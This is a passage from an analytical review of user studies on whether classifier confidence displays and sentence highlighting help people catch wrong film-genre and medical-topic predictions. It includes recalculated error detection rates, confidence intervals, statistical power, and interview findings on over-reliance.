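| Version | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Error detection rate | Seconds per film | Understandability (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 57.7% | 81.0% | 34% | 43.4 | 3.9 |
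| Confidence | 57.7% | 82.0% | 33% | 45.5 | 4.8 |
| Highlighting | 60.4% | 80.0% | 41% | 45.2 | 5.6 |
| Both | 62.2% | 83.1% | 41% | 45.0 | 5.5 |

The paper does not give error detection rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracy and recall figures. The paper uses "recall" for the share of right predictions that people accepted, and the detection rate is the share of wrong ones they rejected. Half of the predictions were right, so accuracy is the average of these two rates, and the detection rate is twice the accuracy minus the recall. With neither aid, this is 2 × 57.7 − 81.0 = 34.4%.

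Highlighting helped people reject about one more wrong prediction in every 15, with little change in how many correct ones they accepted. It did not significantly increase the time they took. Participants kept the highlighting on for just over 60% of the time they spent on each film.

Even when shown both the classifier's confidence and highlighted sentences, participants accepted 59% of the wrong predictions. Qu and colleagues' statement that participants "still accepted about 40% false positives" in the best case matches a different measure, the share of accepted predictions that were wrong.

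### What each aid contributed

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two versions is about 1.3 percentage points, estimated from the published averages and test statistic. The intervals below use this estimate. Unlike the paper's significance tests, they are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | Approximate 95% interval | Significant in the paper |
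|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and neither | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Highlighting and neither | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 | No |
| Both and neither | 4.5 | 2.0 to 7.0 | Yes |
| Both and confidence | 4.5 | 2.0 to 7.0 | Yes |
| Both and highlighting | 1.8 | −0.7 to 4.3 | No |

When confidence bars were the only aid, accuracy was the same as without them, and the detection rate was slightly lower. These results do not support the claim in the researchers' summary that showing confidence alone improved performance. The researchers also credit highlighting alone with better performance. It may have helped, but its gain in accuracy was not significant. It did significantly reduce how often people agreed with the program, from 73.3% to 69.7%.

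Showing confidence may have helped people who already had highlighting. The main evidence is their normalised accuracy, which was 60.9% with both aids and 50.5% with highlighting alone, a significant difference. This measure compares the four people who judged the same ten films using different versions. The worst of the four gets 0%, the best gets 100%, and the others fall in between. It corrects for some sets of films being harder than others, but it can magnify small differences. If three people judge six films correctly and the fourth judges seven correctly, the fourth gets 100% and the others get 0%.

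The researchers suggest that people use confidence to decide how to read the highlighted sentences, treating them as a quick check when confidence is high and with more suspicion when it is low. They found some indirect support in how evenly people divided their highlighting time among a film's genres, measured by entropy, which is highest when the time is equal. Average entropy was 0.894 with highlighting alone and 0.834 with both aids, a significant difference. For a film with two genres, if the entropy is in bits, these values correspond to splits of about 69:31 and 73:27. People were therefore somewhat more selective with both aids, but the paper does not report whether they concentrated on the genres with low confidence.

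Highlighting probably helped by showing users when a label was based on irrelevant text. For one film wrongly labelled Crime, the most strongly highlighted sentence was about an insurance agent with a problem. The word "agent" had probably misled the classifier, and readers could see that the sentence had nothing to do with crime.

The confidence bars were harder to use. Because the program only assigned genres with a probability above 50%, every bar was more than half full. Participants also had to judge two or three genres together. If the classifiers' errors are independent, two genres with 70% confidence each are both correct only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and three genres at 80% are all correct 51% of the time. Three long bars therefore gave participants little reason to suspect that the whole prediction was about as likely to be wrong as right. A single confidence value for the whole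 combination might have worked better.

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing the AI's confidence also added little to other kinds of help. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI judged correctly. Adding its confidence changed this to 84% and did not stop people relying too much on its wrong verdicts.

### Harder genres

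Qu and colleagues conclude that the aids helped more with difficult films. Accuracy ranged from 71% for films labelled Animation to 40% for those labelled Mystery. For films labelled Period Piece, accuracy rose from 38% with neither aid to 52% with both. The researchers suggest that highlighting helped people understand what this genre meant.

This evidence is weak. Period Piece was the only one of the 16 genres where the aids had a significantly different effect, and about one in 16 such tests would be significant by chance. Even with both aids, people did little better on these films than by tossing a coin.

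A genre could also score low because most of the predictions involving it were wrong. Averaged over the four versions, participants judged about 82% of right predictions correctly but only 38% of wrong ones. If nearly all the predictions involving a genre were wrong, participants' accuracy for it would be about 40%, even if it were no harder to recognise than any other. Highlighting would then seem especially useful for that genre because it mainly helped people reject wrong predictions. However, this would explain a gain of only about 7 points, half of the rise for Period Piece.

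### Medical topics in the laboratory

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) tested the same two aids on medical research articles and interviewed participants about how they had used them. All 30 participants had or were studying for a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, but only eight had a background in biomedical science.

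Participants read the title and abstract of an article, along with a medical subject that experts had assigned, such as COVID-19, and judged whether the article was about a more specific topic predicted by a classifier, such as mortality. The program gave a short definition of each topic, and participants could look up unfamiliar terms online. They judged 12 articles with neither aid and 12 with both, and half of the predictions in each set were wrong. Half of the participants started without the aids. No one used just one aid, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

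| Measure | Neither aid | Both aids | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% | No |
| Right predictions accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% | No |
| Error detection rate | 52% | 55% | Not tested |
| Seconds per article | 105 | 120 | Yes |
| Confidence in own decisions (of 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 | Yes |
| Understandability (of 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Usability (of 7) | 5.36 | 5.71 | Yes |

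With both aids, participants caught an average of 3.3 of the six wrong predictions instead of 3.1 (again calculated from accuracy and recall), and spent about three extra minutes on the 12 articles. Their confidence in their own decisions rose far more than their accuracy. Ratings of satisfaction and difficulty did not change significantly.

The film experiment had a similar pattern. People who saw only the confidence bars rated the program easier to understand and use than the plain version, and the task less difficult. They also felt more confident when they agreed with the program, but they were no more accurate.

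*The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news labelling, found that people became more confident after seeing a language model's label and explanation. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.46 points when the label matched the reference and 0.45 when it did not, so the increase was not a useful sign that they were right. Their final labels still matched the reference only about half the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence barely changed when people saw an AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they also saw an explanation, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

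### How people used the aids

In the interviews, participants described their general approach and then explained some of their right and wrong decisions without knowing which were which. The researchers developed the main themes together, and one of them analysed all 30 interviews. The numbers below count only people who mentioned something, so others may have done the same without saying so. People's accounts of their own decisions may be incomplete.

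Many participants used the program's confidence before they started reading, and 21 said it gave them a first impression of whether the topic was right. High confidence led them to expect an easy decision, and some then skimmed the article, while low confidence encouraged closer reading. Reading this way saves effort when confidence is reliable, but surprise failures, where confidence is high but the topic is wrong, get the least careful reading. Two participants also avoided the highlighting when confidence was low, although the highlighted sentences might still have been the most relevant.

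Sixteen participants said they read the highlighted sentences first, spent more time on them or read nothing else. Some made mistakes because important information was in the sentences they skipped, a risk that also appeared in the toxicity experiment. Eleven participants thought highlighting made them faster, but average time rose. Other participants may have slowed down, and the confidence values may also have taken up time. Some people said low confidence or a lack of highlighting made them examine an article for longer. Others spent time working out whether to trust the aids.

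People also used the highlighted sentences to learn about the topics. One participant noticed that "plasma" often appeared in strongly highlighted sentences for hematology, the study of blood, and treated it as a sign of that topic in later articles. Others looked up unfamiliar terms because they appeared in highlighted sentences. This can help a newcomer, but someone who learns a topic from the classifier's keywords may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

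All 30 participants said that they looked for keywords, and some accepted topics because the right words appeared in the wrong context. For example, an abstract might mention a topic only as a subject for future research. People also accepted the topic "mortality" for an article about interviews with suicide survivors because it discussed death, although the topic meant death rates in a population. The classifier worked from individual words and could make the same mistake. In such cases, highlighting the keywords draws people's attention to the same words that misled them.

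After reaching a decision, many participants checked it against the program. Eighteen used the program's confidence for this and 23 used the highlighting. If the program's answer matched theirs, they felt surer, even though both answers could be wrong. This could help explain why participants' confidence rose so much while their accuracy barely changed.

Participants also used the aids to question predictions: 25 mentioned using the highlighting this way, and eight mentioned confidence. A highlighted sentence that made no sense could persuade someone that the program was wrong, but it could also make people give up on the aid. Ten participants lost trust after noticing mistakes, and one stopped using the aids. Qu and colleagues' 2024 work on puzzling words likewise reports that participants in an earlier study ignored highlighted sentences when they could not see why the sentences mattered.

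A few participants left the decision to the program when they were very unsure. Two said they relied on its confidence and one on the highlighting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides some evidence of this tendency. The odds that people would switch to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their own answer. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the program is more likely to be right. But half of the predictions in the medical experiment were wrong, and participants did not know this.

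### What 50% confidence means

Some participants misunderstood the confidence values. Three described rejecting a topic and then seeing a confidence close to 50%. This should have supported their decision, since 50% was the lowest confidence the program could have in a topic it assigned. But they did not find it reassuring, and the researchers think they may have read 50% as "somewhat confident" instead of "very unsure".

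A half-full bar encourages this mistake because it looks like moderate support. The meaning of 50% also depends on the number of possible labels. In the 2011 experiment, the classifier chose among four topics, so 50% was twice the lowest possible confidence. In the medical experiment, the program decided only whether an article belonged to a topic, so 50% meant that both answers were equally likely. The program already rescaled the probabilities of individual sentences so that 0.5 counted as no evidence. If the bars used the same formula, a confidence of 50% would appear as an empty bar and 60% as a bar one-fifth full, though the length would no longer show the probability directly.

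Another difficulty is that the researchers chose the articles so that only half of the predictions were right. If the program used the usual 50% cutoff, every displayed confidence was above 50%, so the program was overconfident on average on these articles. Participants who took the numbers literally would have accepted too many topics. Two participants did not take them literally and rejected correct topics because the confidence was only around 60%.

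Eight participants said that they struggled to interpret the confidence values, particularly small differences between them. Twelve others wrongly thought that a stronger highlight colour meant more keywords in a sentence, when a single influential word could be enough. Eighteen said that the program gave them almost no help on borderline articles. A confidence near 50% and few highlighted sentences showed them that an article was difficult, but did little to help them decide.

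People can also be confused about what a chatbot's confidence means. In interviews, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that some people understood confidence as the probability that an answer was correct, some as agreement among sources, and others as a sign that the AI had already verified its answer. Someone with the last interpretation might see high confidence as a reason not to check the answer.

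### Why only one experiment found a significant gain

Accuracy rose by 4.5 points with both aids in the film experiment and by 3.1 points in the medical one. Only the first gain was significant, but the two are similar in size. With 30 people judging 12 articles in each version, chance alone gives a standard error of around 3.5 points, so the medical results are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 10.

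If the true gain were 4.5 points, an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding it significant. An 80% chance would require roughly 140 participants. The laboratory study was too small to show that the aids fail to improve accuracy, though researchers could still learn from its interviews how people used them. Researchers also need to justify the sample size of a qualitative study, for example by continuing until new interviews add little. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found no justification for sample size in any of the 27 qualitative papers it examined.

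The number of participants needed can vary enormously between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) used results from two data sets to estimate how many people would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy among six versions of a program. It estimated 154 people for data on credit applicants and 22,395 for the other data set. Such estimates depend on the differences observed, so the second may be so large mainly because the six versions had almost the same effect.

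The tasks also differed. Most people know what a romance or a crime film is, but many of the laboratory participants had to learn what both the article and the topic meant. Neither aid explained medical terms, so both could have been less useful for medical articles, but the results are too imprecise to show whether they were. Unaided accuracy was about the same in the two experiments (57.7% and 60.0%), although participants spent more than twice as long on an article as on a film.

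The larger difference was in how often people accepted predictions. Without aids, they accepted 73% of predictions in the film experiment and 58% in the medical one. This explains most of the gap between the unaided detection rates of 34% and 52%, since people who reject more predictions will catch more wrong ones even if they are no better at recognising them. The medical participants also rejected more correct predictions. They may have been more cautious because the subject was unfamiliar, or because they expected to discuss their decisions with a researcher afterwards.
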